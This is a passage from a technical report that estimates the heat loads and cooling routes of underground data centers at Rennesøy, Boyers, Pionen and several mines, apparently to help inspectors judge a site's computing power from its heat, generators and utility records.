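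The farm was still only a plan in October 2024, when Aslesen and colleagues wrote their study. Statsforvalteren i Rogaland's *Vedtak om tillatelse etter forurensningsloven* (2026), the decision that accompanied the permit, records that Green Mountain told the county governor's office it had not yet found a workable arrangement with anyone to take the heat at Rennesøy. All the warm seawater therefore still returns to the fjord. At 18°C, it would now also be slightly too cool for the lobsters.

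A similar project has gone ahead at Rjukan, an inland town in Telemark where Green Mountain has another data center. The company's page *Heat Reuse* describes a link, running since autumn 2025, to Hima Seafood's land-based trout farm 800 metres away. The farm uses the heat to warm its tanks and can send the cooled water back to help cool the data center. While it needs the heat, the farm serves as one of the data center's heat sinks.

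The companies are testing the system at up to 1.75 MW and hope to expand it to 8 MW, according to Capacity. The test covers only a small part of the site's heat. Digitalisation World's *Green Mountain expands capacity at Norwegian data centre* reports that one extension at Rjukan added 4.5 MW of capacity. That extension alone could produce more than twice as much heat as the trout farm now takes.

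The Rjukan data center is almost certainly above ground. Its 4.5 MW extension converted and enlarged an existing building, and Rennesøy is the only site in Green Mountain's list described as being inside a mountain. The trout farm therefore shows that a fish farm can use a data center's heat, but it is not an example of one using heat from an underground site.

### Why the larger campuses are above ground

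Green Mountain has done most of its recent building on the surface. Its campus at Enebakk, outside Oslo, has a three-storey building and a total site capacity of 93 MW, according to Mission Critical's *Green Mountain completes expansion of data center in Oslo*. Green Mountain says it is building two data center buildings at Undheim, near Stavanger, with a maximum capacity of 100 MW for a single customer. Either campus could draw more than three times as much power as Rennesøy is expected to use in 2029.

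The company does not seem to have said publicly why it chose to build these sites above ground, but its plans for another campus, at Kalberg, suggest part of the reason. *Green Mountain plans to establish a new data centre at Kalberg* (Alsop, 2023) reports that a large international client wanted to move in quickly and be near the new Fagrafjell transformer station, one of the strongest points on the Norwegian grid. A developer can put up a new building beside a transformer station but cannot choose the location of an old ammunition store. Byrkjedal noted in 2016 that Rennesøy could not run at full scale until the local grid company upgraded its power supply.

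Lack of space is the other likely reason. Alexander de Flon Rønning, the company's design and product manager, told Mission Critical that Rennesøy had no spare rooms and the company could not blast out more of the mountain. He was explaining why he needed compact equipment, and may have been referring only to that project. But the company told the county governor's office that it had no current plans to remove rock. Undheim will have 70,000 square metres of floor space, about three times as much as Rennesøy.

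The mountain also doesn't save much energy. Green Mountain gives an average PUE of 1.2 for Undheim, which will use air and liquid cooling, and 1.18 for Rennesøy. For 80 MW of computers, the difference is 1.6 MW, which is unlikely to outweigh a faster start or a better grid connection.

These are commercial reasons, and a state that wanted to hide a data center might accept a slower and more expensive project. The size of the former NATO store also limits Rennesøy. Lefdal's mine is much larger and already has 80 MW running or under construction. An old ammunition store like Rennesøy can hold a data center of a few tens of megawatts. For 100 MW or more, a state would need a much bigger cavity, several smaller ones, or new excavation.

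## Iron Mountain, Pennsylvania: an underground lake and a chiller plant on the surface

Iron Mountain, a company best known for storing organisations' paper records, runs a data center in a former limestone mine at Boyers, in western Pennsylvania. The site, WPA-1, is 220 feet (67 m) underground. Part of the mine has flooded, and Iron Mountain has used this underground lake as a heat sink since 2013. In 2018 the company added a chiller plant on the surface.

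U.S. Steel mined the limestone from 1902 to 1950 and then stored its corporate records in the tunnels to protect them from atomic bombs, according to Computerworld, whose reporter toured the site around 2009. Iron Mountain bought the storage business in 1998. More than 230 vaults hold films, patents, pension files and other records, and most of the people who work there are federal employees, according to Associated Press' *Iron Mountain mine expands to hold data secure near Pittsburgh* (2017). CBS News' *Expansive Iron Mountain Storage Facility Getting Even Bigger To Meet Growing Needs* lists the mine's total space as four million square feet. The data center occupies 330,000 square feet, or about 8% of that, according to Iron Mountain's *Western Pennsylvania Data Center* page.

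### Cooling before and after 2013

The mine has had computer rooms since the 1980s. Around 2009, Iron Mountain was testing cheaper ways to cool them in Room 48, a 4,100-square-foot experimental hall. Accounts of the equipment differ. Computerworld describes a "motorized chiller tower" that used lake water to cool hot air from the data center's ducts. Data Center Knowledge describes free cooling with air from elsewhere in the mine and no chillers. Network Computing's *Iron Mountain's Underground* places the cooling equipment in a hallway outside the room. Whichever account is right, the heat went into the mine's lake, air or rock, at least at first.

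Iron Mountain also credited the limestone with some of the cooling. Samson reports in *The green IT stars of 2010* that the walls absorb 1.5 BTU of heat per square foot per hour, about 5 watts per square metre. Room 48 had power for 200 watts of equipment per square foot, or 820 kW in all. At Samson's rate, 4,100 square feet of roof would absorb 1.8 kW, about 0.2% of the full load.

Charles Doughty, then Iron Mountain's vice president of engineering, told Computerworld that he wanted to cool the data center using only water pumped from the lake and back. The company commissioned a lake-water cooling system in 2013, enlarged it in 2015 and added the surface plant in 2018, according to *Iron Mountain Data Centers*, a Better Buildings Solution Center page on a US Department of Energy website.

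The lake was a selling point when Iron Mountain began marketing its data centers more widely in May 2013. Data Center Knowledge's *Iron Mountain is Taking the Data Center Underground* (2013) reported that lake water would remove the expense of "energy-hungry chillers". The company then had up to 10 MW available and was fitting out "several megawatts" of space. Butler Eagle's *Doubling Down on Data* describes the $200 million expansion that followed as five phases of about a year each. The site had chillers again in 2018, a year before the expansion was due to end.

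### How the lake loop works

Pumps at the reservoir lift lake water into a heat exchanger, where it absorbs the data center's heat before flowing back to the lake. On the other side of the exchanger, a second set of pumps drives the building loop, which collects heat from the computer rooms. Iron Mountain has installed spare reservoir pumps, exchangers and building pumps, so that staff can take one out of service without stopping the cooling.

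The lake stays at about 57°F (14°C) all year, according to slides Jim Henry of Iron Mountain presented in January 2026 (Better Buildings Solution Center, *From the Ground Up*, 2026). That is 6°C warmer than the fjord water at Lefdal and Rennesøy, but still cold enough to cool ordinary air-cooled servers without a chiller. The slides also describe the water as alkaline, with no fish or bugs. The heat exchangers therefore don't collect the mussels and algae that can clog seawater systems.

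Iron Mountain's *In the media* (2024) describes the system as closed-loop. The two Norwegian sites keep taking in new cold seawater, but the reservoir pumps at Boyers draw repeatedly on the same lake. Removing 15.5 MW of heat with a 10°C rise in water temperature takes about 370 litres of water a second. At that rate, the pumps would move the lake's whole volume through the exchangers in one to two weeks.

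### The 34% improvement in PUE

Better Buildings Solution Center reports a 34% saving in PUE at the site. Iron Mountain (2021) gives the same figure "since baseline" in a set of slides but does not name the baseline year. Another slide calls it a "34% annual improvement", which cannot mean 34% every year, because PUE would fall below its minimum of 1 within a few years.

What the 34% covers depends on the missing baseline year. Iron Mountain joined the Better Buildings Challenge, the energy-saving program behind the figure, in 2016. If the baseline is from about then, it already includes the lake, and the 34% would come mainly from later changes. If it is from before 2013, the 34% would include the effect of switching to lake water. The 2021 slides also credit better separation of hot and cold air and work with customers on their racks.

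An older Iron Mountain fact sheet gives a design PUE of less than 1.3. If the 34% fall in PUE ended at 1.3, it started at 1.97, which is high but believable for computer rooms of the 1980s and 1990s. The 34% is therefore reasonable evidence that the site became much more efficient, but weak evidence of how much heat the lake can absorb.

### 15.5 MW or 40 MW?

Iron Mountain has published two different capacities for Boyers. Its current page gives 15.5 MW. An older page, *When Security & Compliance Matter Most*, gives "40 MW total potential capacity", and the slides from March 2021 omit "potential". The larger number is what the data center could consume if it grew to 500,000 square feet, according to the Associated Press in 2017. Five months after the slides, Data Center Frontier's *Iron Mountain Lands 2.4 MW Lease at Pa. Underground Data Center* (2021) gave the potential IT capacity as just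 over 15 MW.

The most reliable capacity figures are the ones Iron Mountain gives investors. Its *Q1 2026 Supplemental Financial Information* (2026) lists 14.2 MW of leasable capacity at "WPA-1 and Other", of which 88.7%, or 12.6 MW, is leased. A little of that may be at smaller sites. datacenterHawk's *Iron Mountain Data Centers · WPA-1* also gives 14.2 MW, with nothing under construction or planned.

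| Capacity | Status |
|---|---|
| 40 MW | Possible, in a larger data center that the company has not built |
| 15.5 MW | Total power capacity on the operator's current page |
| 14.2 MW | Available to lease, March 2026 |
| 12.6 MW | Leased, March 2026 |
| Not published | In use |

*Capacity figures for Boyers.*

The Pennsylvania Department of Environmental Protection's *State Only Natural Minor Operating Permit* (2026), an air permit, provides an independent check on the data center's power load. It lists 23 emergency diesel generators at the mine and assigns 15 of them to the data center. Those 15 engines total about 31,800 horsepower, or 23.7 MW, enough to generate roughly 22.5 MW of electricity. At the design PUE of 1.3, 15.5 MW of computers would need 20.2 MW, which the 15 generators could supply with about one large machine to spare. Even all 23 generators together could not supply 40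 MW. The permit also records five other proposed emission sources, probably generators, that the company never built.

The Boyers data center stopped growing near 15 MW, even though it had floor space for more. At the density of Room 48, 330,000 square feet would hold 66 MW of equipment. Iron Mountain has mostly expanded elsewhere, and its AZP-2 site in Phoenix alone offers 46.5 MW. The reasons may be commercial, as with Green Mountain, but a much larger data center at Boyers would also have been hard to cool with the lake.

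### How fast would the lake warm up?

The lake's heat capacity is the energy needed to warm all of it by one degree. Multiplying area, depth, density and specific heat gives that figure. For a lake of 35 acres (141,600 square metres) with an assumed mean depth of 3 m:

**141,600 × 3 × 1,000 × 4,180 ≈ 1.8 × 10¹² joules per °C**

A load of 15.5 MW gives off 1.3 × 10¹² joules a day. If all of that heat stayed in the lake, the water would warm by about 0.75°C a day. A load of 3 MW, closer to what the company was fitting out in 2013, would warm it by about 0.15°C a day.

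The real lake is shallower, at four to eight feet (1.2 to 2.4 m) deep according to Computerworld. At 1.8 m, the middle of that range, it would hold about 259,000 cubic metres, and 15.5 MW of heat would warm it by 1.2°C a day.

The lake's area is less certain. Henry's slides and the Better Buildings page both give 35 acres. Iron Mountain's current marketing page gives 100, and Computerworld wrote of "hundreds of acres". The slides also mention "isolation to maintain water level", so the 35 acres may be a walled-off part of a larger flooded area. The 35-acre figure is better for this calculation because it appears in the two descriptions of the cooling system.

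| Area and mean depth | Warming per day at 3 MW | Warming per day at 15.5 MW | Days to warm by 10°C at 15.5 MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 acres, 3 m (assumed) | 0.15°C | 0.75°C | 13 |
| 35 acres, 1.2 m | 0.36°C | 1.9°C | 5 |
| 35 acres, 1.8 m | 0.24°C | 1.2°C | 8 |
| 35 acres, 2.4 m | 0.18°C | 0.93°C | 11 |
| 100 acres, 1.8 m | 0.08°C | 0.43°C | 23 |

*How fast the Boyers lake would warm if no heat escaped from it.*

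These figures are based on the water mixing completely. If warm water returned close to the intake, the pumps would start drawing it in much sooner. Pillars of rock, which miners usually leave to hold up the roof, would reduce the volume of water.

Air-cooled rooms would probably have cooling problems before the lake had warmed by 10°C. The newest AI servers accept water at 45°C, which would let the lake warm by about 26°C, to 40°C. But at 15.5 MW and a depth of 1.8 m, it would reach that temperature in three weeks. In any flooded mine, a million cubic metres of water can absorb 1 MW for about 480 days while warming by 10°C. Absorbing a year's heat from 15.5 MW with the same warming would take nearly 12 million cubic metres, or 45 lakes like this one.

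### Where the heat must go

The lake has taken in heat for more than twelve years and is still cool. Published temperatures have risen from 50°F around 2009 to 53°F in 2017 and 57°F in 2026. These figures imply a rise of 4°C, though they may be rounded or come from measurements in different places. Even if the whole rise is real, it accounts for only about three days of heat at 15.5 MW, so almost all the heat the data center has put into the lake has since left it.

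Some of it went into the rock. The flow of heat from warm water into cooler rock falls over time, roughly as

**heat flow per square metre = k × ΔT ÷ √(π × α × t)**

where k is the rock's thermal conductivity (about 2.5 watts per metre per degree for limestone), ΔT is the temperature difference, α is the rate at which heat spreads through the rock (about 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ square metres a second) and t is the time in seconds. For a lake 4°C warmer than its bed, this gives about 1 watt per square metre after a year, or 0.14 MW over 35 acres. After ten years it is down to about 0.04 MW. Allowing as much again for the roof and walls would still leave the rock absorbing less than 0.3 MW.

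Groundwater could carry heat away if enough of it flowed through the lake. Removing 1 MW of heat with water that warms by 4°C takes 60 litres a second, enough to replace the whole lake every 50 days. Such a large flow seems unlikely here, because Computerworld describes groundwater seeping into the low point of the mine beneath a shale roof that keeps water out, and the operator reports a steady water level.

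Water could also be evaporated into the mine's air, but ventilation would then have to carry the vapour outside. Air at 14°C can hold about 12 grams of water vapour per cubic metre. If fresh air arrived half saturated, the mine would need nearly 70 cubic metres of it a second for each megawatt of heat. Iron Mountain also has reason to limit evaporation because paper and film last longer in dry air.

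None of these routes looks able to remove several megawatts, so most of the heat from a data center with 12.6 MW under lease probably leaves through the surface plant. Iron Mountain calls the plant "supplementary", which would be accurate only if customers used a small part of the power they lease or the lake lost far more heat than estimated here. The lake may have provided enough cooling between 2013 and 2018 because its heat load was still small and older rooms may have had other cooling.

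An open lake would shed heat much better. Cooling ponds typically lose around 30 watts per square metre for every degree the heat load warms them, through evaporation, radiation and contact with the air. A 35-acre pond would lose about 4 MW per degree, so it could take 15.5 MW indefinitely and warm by less than 4°C. An open fjord loses heat the same way over a far larger surface, and tides bring in new water. The roof over the Boyers lake cuts it off from the outside air, so the operator has to provide another way to carry the heat outside.

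### Why Iron Mountain built a plant on the surface

According to Better Buildings Solution Center, the 2018 plant was built to add another layer of reliability and to save energy in winter by using outside air. Henry's slide from January 2026 suggests a third reason. The mention of the plant is followed directly by "the lake has a cooling capacity!", which in context almost certainly means that the lake can take only so much heat.

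The winter saving also makes more sense if the lake was running short of cooling capacity. Lake cooling needs only pumps and no refrigeration, while an outdoor plant needs pumps and fans. The plant would therefore save little in winter if the lake could handle the full load. If the lake would otherwise get too warm, the plant helps because the outside air can absorb the heat on cold days while the lake cools down.

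Long before the plant existed, Doughty had an idea for using winter air, which he described to Computerworld. He would drill a shaft from the hillside to the lake, let cold air turn the water to slush, and use the slush for cooling in summer. Cooling the lake from 14°C to freezing and turning a fifth of it to ice would store enough cold to absorb a 3 MW heat load for about four months, but a 15.5 MW load for only 24 days.

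On the Better Buildings page, Iron Mountain also promises "an unlimited run time of cool water". According to a notice on the web version, Better Buildings Solution Center's *Iron Mountain Data Centers* (2020), partners supply the information, which does not represent the Department of Energy's view. The phrase also appears in the 2021 slides, which list Henry as a contact. Five years later, however, Henry told an audience that the lake had a capacity.

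Both statements can be right if "unlimited" refers to backup cooling. Most data centers store only enough chilled water for a few minutes after a chiller fails. The lake could not absorb 15.5 MW permanently, but it would last eight days at full load, or longer at a lower load, which is more time than almost any repair would take.

The lake stores cold water, and its pumps need electricity, so the site also has diesel generators. Penn State's *Pennsylvania Report Supplement* (2025) repeats the claim of unlimited storage and contrasts it with standard diesel backup generators, as if the lake could replace them.

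### What is known about the surface plant

The plant consists of free-cooling chillers, which normally have an outdoor coil that cools the water directly in cold weather and compressors for when the air is too warm. The outside air probably stays at the surface while water carries the heat up, although the Better Buildings Solution Center describes "bringing in" outside air.

The size of the shafts drilled at the site shows why water is more practical than air. Brayman Construction's *Iron Mountain Boyers* describes eleven shafts, up to 240 feet deep and 42 inches (1.07 m) wide, that the contractor completed in March 2016 for "various utilities". With air moving at 10 metres a second, one of these shafts could carry about 9 cubic metres a second, enough to remove only 0.1 MW at a 10°C rise. The same shaft has room for two 40 cm water pipes, one up and one down, which could carry nearly 8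 MW. Two shafts could therefore carry all 15.5 MW, though Brayman does not specify which utilities the shafts hold.

As at Lefdal, a closed water circuit needs little pumping power despite the height difference, which here is 67 m.

The Blue Book's *Iron Mountain Chiller Project*, a contractor's listing, describes a $5 million job that included drilling through the mine's ceiling to chillers above ground, laying concrete pads and building bulletproof concrete walls to protect the chillers. The listing is undated and may describe the 2018 plant or other chillers at the site.

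Iron Mountain does not appear to have published the plant's capacity or the number of chillers. An air-cooled chiller of about 1 MW is typically close in size to a 40-foot shipping container, and a plant that could handle most of the site's load would probably need around ten or more. Walls can shield the chillers from the side, but the fans need open sky above.

The air permit can't be used to count the chillers because it covers only equipment that emits pollutants. It lists the horsepower of every diesel engine, which is enough for a fair estimate of the data center's maximum power, but it does not mention the chiller plant on the surface. One of its general conditions allows the company to install air-conditioning systems without a new approval.

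## Pionen, Stockholm: from cooling towers to the city heating network

Pionen is a data center in a former civil-defence shelter, 30 m under the Vita Bergen park in central Stockholm. The Swedish internet provider Bahnhof opened it in September 2008. The site has no fjord or lake to cool it, so for the first five years cooling towers released its heat into the air near the entrance. Since January 2014 Bahnhof has sold the heat to the city's district heating network, which pipes hot water to buildings across Stockholm.

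### The bunker and its power

Alger (2012), in *The Art of the Data Center*, gives the bunker's area as 1,000 square metres, half of it for servers. Bahnhof blasted out 4,000 cubic metres of rock to make that much room. The company executive Alger interviewed wished they had removed more, because customers had already taken nearly all the cabinets.

Data Center Map's directory page *Bahnhof* lists the finished site's power as 0.8 MW but doesn't specify whether that includes cooling. The battery backup allows a rough check. According to Eaton's *A rock-solid data center, 30 meters below Stockholm*, the supplier installed an 825 kVA system and later added a 275 kVA unit for more capacity and redundancy. Battery systems of this type typically deliver about 0.9 kW per kVA, so the first system could support about 740 kW of computers. The later unit is exactly a third of its size, so it may well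 be a spare module.

Alger gives an average of 5.7 kW per cabinet. At that density, 0.8 MW would supply 140 cabinets. Each would have 3.6 square metres of floor, which is normal, so the 0.8 MW is probably IT power, equal to about 2% of what Lefdal had in operation in March 2026. Bahnhof doesn't publish how much of the 0.8 MW its customers use.

### Cooling before 2014

Bahnhof first considered using the rock as its heat sink. The executive told Alger that the company would have had to drill under several hundred homes, and that the heat would eventually "warm up the entire mountain". The arithmetic supports the second claim. A cubic metre of granite takes about 2.2 megajoules to warm by one degree, so a year's heat from 0.8 MW would warm 1.1 million cubic metres by 10°C, equal to a cube more than 100 m on each side. The next year's heat would require the same volume of rock again.

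Bahnhof chose outside air instead, with conventional refrigeration for warmer weather. Pingdom's article on the newly opened site, *The world's most super-designed data center*, lists 1.5 MW of cooling from Baltimore Aircoil, a manufacturer of cooling towers. This installed capacity is nearly twice the IT power. The towers also had to shed heat from the chillers' compressors, but much of the difference must have been spare capacity.

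The outside air probably cooled water in the towers rather than blowing through the server hall. Pionen also has a ventilation shaft to the top of the hill, but the executive described it only as a source of breathing air, and in all later accounts the heat leaves near the street. If the shaft has an area of 4 square metres, air moving through it at 10 metres a second could remove about 0.5 MW of heat at a 10°C temperature rise.

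### Why the towers made fog

Stockholm Exergi's *H&M*, a collection of customer stories from the company that now buys the heat, describes a "characteristic plume of steam" outside Pionen's door. Carrier's *Innovative HVAC Solution Turns Data Centers into District Heating Sources* (2022), a case study by the company that made the new cooling equipment, mentions only occasional fog at street level. Both companies were selling a replacement for the towers and had reason to exaggerate the problem, so Carrier's milder description is probably more accurate.

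The fog from a cooling tower consists of tiny water droplets. Air leaves the tower warm and holding nearly as much water vapour as it can, then mixes with the colder air outside. Air can hold much less vapour as it cools, so the mixture often contains more than it can hold, and the excess condenses.

Suppose saturated air leaves the tower at 25°C, carrying 23 grams of vapour per cubic metre, and mixes with an equal volume of winter air at 0°C that carries 4 grams. The mixture is about 12.5°C and contains 13.5 grams per cubic metre, but air at that temperature can hold only 11. About 1 gram of the extra 2.5 turns into fog. The rest stays as vapour because condensation warms the air slightly, so it can hold more. On a summer day when the outside air is 25°C and half saturated, the tower air might leave at 28°C. An equal mixture would contain about 19 grams and could hold 25, so no fog would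 form.

The same computers can therefore produce a thick plume in January and no visible plume in July, although the towers evaporate water in both months (up to 28 tonnes a day for 0.8 MW). An inspector who sees no fog on a warm, dry day can infer very little about the load. Fog in cold weather is better evidence that a site is rejecting heat, but the heat may not come from computers, because supermarkets and ice rinks also have cooling plants.

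The fog at Pionen was a nuisance, but it didn't reveal a secret location, since Bahnhof publishes the address and invites visitors. On a cold day, anyone in the street could see that something inside the shelter was producing heat, despite its 40 cm steel door and the 30 m of granite overhead.

### How the heat pumps work

Carrier replaced the towers with two heat pump chillers, which work like any other chiller except that the operator also uses the heat from the hot side. Cooling inside the server hall did not change much. *Eld i berget!*, a brochure by the operator, Bahnhof, describes fan units that blow cold air up through the raised floor and deliver about 100 kW of cooling each. Eight would cover 0.8 MW.

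Chilled water carries the heat from these units to the heat pumps, where it boils a refrigerant into vapour. A compressor then squeezes the vapour, making it hotter than the water in the heating network. As the vapour condenses back to liquid, it releases its heat, which heats water to up to 70°C. The refrigerant then expands and cools, and the cycle repeats.

The heat pumps warm cooler water from the network. Fortum Värme's *Profitable recovery with Open District Heating* (2015), a leaflet the heating company published under its former name, gives 35 to 50°C as the usual temperature of water returning from customers' buildings. Pressure and temperature in a city network can change quickly, so Carrier also modified the pipework and controls to keep the heat pumps running through these changes.

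Bahnhof kept two conventional chillers as backup that could take over the whole cooling load. According to Carrier's *Bahnhof*, they were almost new, because Bahnhof had installed them in 2013. The heat pumps still appear to be in use. *Beneath Stockholm*, a June 2026 blog article from All Things Nordic, reports that Pionen feeds its heat into the district heating system.

### The energy balance

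Engineers rate a heat pump by its heating coefficient, which is the heat delivered divided by the electricity used. The heat delivered includes the compressor's electricity, so with a coefficient of 3, each unit of electricity moves two units of heat out of the server hall and delivers three to the network. For 0.8 MW of computers:

**compressor power = 0.8 ÷ (3 − 1) = 0.4 MW**

**heat delivered = 0.8 + 0.4 = 1.2 MW**

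The coefficient of 3 is a realistic assumption. *Life Cycle Analysis for Emissions of Scientific Computing Centres* (2025) uses the same ratio for a hypothetical heat pump at a university computing center in Umeå. Thermodynamics limits the coefficient to the hot side's temperature in kelvin divided by the temperature difference between the two sides. If the heat pumps cool water to 10°C and heat water to 70°C, the limit is 343 ÷ 60, or 5.7. Real machines typically reach about half of that, which is close to 3.

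Bahnhof's brochure lists the two heat pumps at a combined 1 MW but does not specify whether this is the heat they remove or the heat they deliver.

| Case | Heat removed, MW | Compressor power, MW | Heat delivered, MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full 0.8 MW of computers | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| 1 MW is the heat delivered | 0.67 | 0.33 | 1.0 |
| 1 MW is the heat removed | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

*Pionen's energy balance with a heating coefficient of 3.*

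If the 1 MW is heat delivered, the heat pumps could not remove the full 0.8 MW alone, and one of the backup chillers would have to help at full load.

Carrier advertises a "theoretical" PUE below 1.0 for Pionen, which it reaches by counting the hot water as a credit. Without that credit the minimum is 1, and the compressors add 0.5 whenever they run at this coefficient, so total consumption is at least 1.2 MW for 0.8 MW of computers. Someone who knew only that total and assumed Lefdal's PUE of 1.15 would estimate the computers' load at 1.04 MW, 30% too high.

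A pipe 10 cm across is enough to connect the data center to the network, because carrying 1.2 MW with a 25°C temperature rise takes 11.5 litres of water a second. The heat then leaves through thousands of radiators and taps around the city, so when the heat pumps handle the full load, a plume no longer forms at the entrance.

### When the network can't take the heat

The servers produce heat all year, but Stockholm needs much less heating in summer. Bahnhof doesn't appear to have explained what Pionen does then. Pionen could keep supplying heat at a low price or for free, since the network still supplies hot tap water, or it could switch to the backup chillers.

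During the installation, Gustav Bergquist, Bahnhof's technical chief, told the property magazine Fastighetstidningen that the heat pumps would produce cooling more cheaply than a cooling tower even if Bahnhof earned nothing from the heat. That seems inconsistent with the electricity they use. The heat pumps need 0.4 MW to remove 0.8 MW of heat, while a chiller that moves five units of heat per unit of electricity needs 0.16 MW, plus some for the tower. Bergquist may have been counting water and maintenance too. If electricity were the only cost, Bahnhof would save money by using the backup chillers whenever the price of heat is low.

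Carrier describes the backup chillers as water-cooled, so they have no outdoor fans of their own and must pass their heat to another stream of water. The old cooling towers are the most likely outlet. Carrier reports that the project ended the use of the towers, but not that anyone removed them, and the chillers could not work as backup without the towers or a substitute.

Other suppliers to the network kept a way to release heat outdoors. The Coop grocery store in Fortum Värme's leaflet still has its rooftop cooler. WSP's *Ökad anslutning till Öppen Fjärrvärme* (2017), a consultancy report for the city, describes a food-cooling plant in Stockholm's meatpacking district that releases its heat outdoors through closed towers in summer. The plant also has to do this on very cold days, when the network there needs water hotter than 72°C, the highest temperature the plant's heat pumps can reach.

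Pionen's heat pumps have a similar limit of 70°C. Across most of Stockholm, the supply water varies from 68°C to about 100°C depending on the weather. WSP explains that some parts of the network have enough flow to accept cooler water even in winter, and Pionen may be in one of them. If it isn't, Bahnhof would need the cooling towers in cold weather, when they produce the most fog.

Bahnhof's Thule data center, also in Stockholm, has another option because it also connects to the city's district cooling network. Thule delivers heat mainly when the outdoor temperature is below 7°C, about half the year, according to Fortum Värme's *Data center cooling with heat recovery* (2017). No similar cooling connection is on record for Pionen. An inspector who finds idle towers at a site like this should therefore ask when they last ran and where the heat is going now.

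### Selling the heat

Stockholm Exergi buys surplus heat under a scheme called Open District Heating. In 2015 it offered data centers contracts of ten years plus a five-year extension, according to Fortum Värme's *Open District Heating* (2015). The data center bought the heat pump, and the heating company paid for the connection. Pionen's contract isn't public, but if it was signed on those terms when deliveries began, it could run until early 2029.

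WSP lists the 2017 prices. Under a spot contract, the seller chose when to deliver, and the heating company published hourly prices a day ahead. The highest-paying version paid 64 to 647 Swedish kronor (SEK) per megawatt-hour, depending on the outdoor temperature, and nothing at 19°C or warmer. Under a call contract, the heating company decided when to take the heat. It paid SEK 747 a year for each kilowatt the seller kept available, plus SEK 100 to 150 for each megawatt-hour delivered.

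Stockholm Exergi has been moving suppliers to a combined contract since 2023. Under it, suppliers must deliver heat up to an agreed power, normally at 68°C, but the company can limit how much it takes. It pays for both the available power and the heat delivered. Stockholm Exergi's *Produktblad tjänster Öppen Fjärrvärme* (2023) estimates the income at about SEK 2 million a year for 1 MW over 5,000 hours, or SEK 400 per megawatt-hour. Pionen's 1.2 MW would earn about SEK 2.4 million on the same basis.

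A buyer that pays by the megawatt-hour has to measure the heat it receives. At the Coop store, Fortum Värme spent SEK 100,000 on the connection, including the equipment to measure the heat the store delivered. A heat meter records the flow of water and its temperature before and after heating, then calculates the heat with the same formula an inspector would use at an outfall. The heating company's billing records are therefore a close equivalent to the outflow measurements missing for Lefdal, and they are separate from anything the operator reports under EU energy rules.

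Those records would give a fair estimate of the computer load. If the meter showed a steady 1.2 MW, a heating coefficient of 3 would imply 0.8 MW removed from the server hall, and a coefficient of 4 would imply 0.9 MW. Measuring the heat pumps' electricity use would show which coefficient applies. The meter doesn't record heat that leaves through a cooling tower, so winter readings are more useful than summer ones at a site that switches between towers and the heating network.

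The heating company may not be independent of the state that inspectors are checking. The city owns half of the company, Stockholm Exergi, according to the EU Covenant of Mayors' *Stockholm, Sweden* (2023). A government that ran both the data center and the heating company could withhold or alter the billing records, so inspectors would instead have to compare the heat entering the whole network with the heat its customers used.

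Pionen is too small for its effect to show up in that comparison. If it supplied 1.2 MW all year, it would deliver 10.5 gigawatt-hours, or 0.13% of the 8,236 gigawatt-hours Fortum Värme delivered in 2016. An 80 MW data center with the same kind of heat pumps would supply 120 MW, or nearly 13% of the year's heat, and the company's other plants would burn noticeably less fuel.

WSP also suggests using utility records to find businesses with heat to sell, by looking for customers who buy district cooling in winter, when ordinary buildings need little. Only six of the buildings run by the city's property office used a measurable amount of it between November 2016 and February 2017. The same search could help an inspector find an undeclared data center that buys its cooling from a utility, though it would miss one like Pionen that makes its own.

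## Mines and tunnels without cold water nearby

Most mines have no fjord or lake beside them, so the heat has to go into the outside air. An operator can use piped water to carry the heat to chillers or dry coolers outdoors, or can keep the cooling equipment underground and move large volumes of air in and out. LightEdge in Kansas City and Bluebird in Springfield both run data centers in Missouri limestone mines, but LightEdge put its chillers in a yard on the surface and Bluebird put them in the mine. The Chinese internet company Tencent uses outside air to cool a much larger tunnel site in Guizhou province. Intacture, in the San Romedio dolomite mine in northern Italy, opened in June 2026.

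| Site | Capacity | Final heat sink | In the open | Date of information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LightEdge, Kansas City | 1.5 MW planned for the first phase | Outside air | Chillers and generators in a yard | 2013–2014 |
| Bluebird, Springfield | 6 MW of generators installed, enough for about 2.6 MW of IT power (estimate) | Outside air, through a shaft | The top of the shaft | About 2018–2023 |
| Tencent's tunnels, Gui'an | Room for 50,000 servers, or about 20 MW (estimate) | Outside air, through shafts | Five portals and the tops of the shafts | About 2018–2026 |
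| Intacture, San Romedio | 5 MW possible after expansion | Almost certainly outside air | Not published | 2024–October 2026 |

*Four sites without cold water nearby. None of the operators appears to publish the power in use.*

### LightEdge: chillers in a yard

SubTropolis is a former limestone mine that its owner, Hunt Midwest, rents out as a business park. The cloud company LightEdge opened a data center there in April 2014, with a first phase of 60,000 square feet. Miller (2013), in *LightEdge Opens Underground Data Center at SubTropolis*, reported that LightEdge planned for 1.5 MW of "critical power", mostly for the computers, and would begin with two chillers in part of a six-acre yard outside the mine.

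Data Center Knowledge's *Inside SubTropolis* (2014) includes an aerial photograph of the yard that holds the chillers and generators. The heat therefore almost certainly leaves the mine in water, as at Iron Mountain's site in Boyers, and goes into the air at the surface.

The plans also listed four generators with a combined capacity of 4.2 MW. At the industry-average PUE of 1.52, a site with 1.5 MW of computers would draw 2.3 MW, so LightEdge must have allowed for spare generators or growth. An analyst who identified the generators from the air and assumed they all ran at full power would estimate the computer load at 2.8 MW, almost twice the planned figure.

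These figures are old. SubTropolis Technology Center's *Newsroom* lists another LightEdge expansion, finished in July 2020, so the site probably now has more than 1.5 MW. Millions of square feet of mine are available for expansion, and two substations are nearby.

### Bluebird: chillers inside the mine

Bluebird's data center is 85 feet (26 m) underground in another limestone mine, which is now mostly warehouses. SpringNet, the local telecoms utility, first planned to keep the generators and cooling equipment on the surface. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, its managers worried about aircraft and moved everything into the mine, according to DCD's *Growing underground* (2020). The site opened in 2003, and Bluebird bought it in 2014.

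The mine air stays at about 18°C all year. According to an undated Data Center Knowledge article, probably from 2018, fans draw in this air for the chillers, and a shaft takes the heated air straight out so that it doesn't mix with the cool air in the passages. Fresh air replaces it. The rock can cool that fresh air in summer and warm it in winter, but over a full year the data center's heat ends up outside.

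Bluebird drilled the shaft during an expansion, when the mine's ordinary ventilation could no longer handle the generator exhaust. DCD gives its depth as 65 feet, the same as the thickness of the rock overhead, and its width as 13 feet (4 m). Data Center Knowledge describes a "13-square foot shaft" (1.2 square metres). Air moving through an opening that size at 10 metres a second, and leaving 15°C warmer than it entered, would remove about 0.2 MW. A round shaft 4 m wide has ten times the area and would remove 2.2 MW at the same speed and temperature rise, so DCD's version is almost certainly right.

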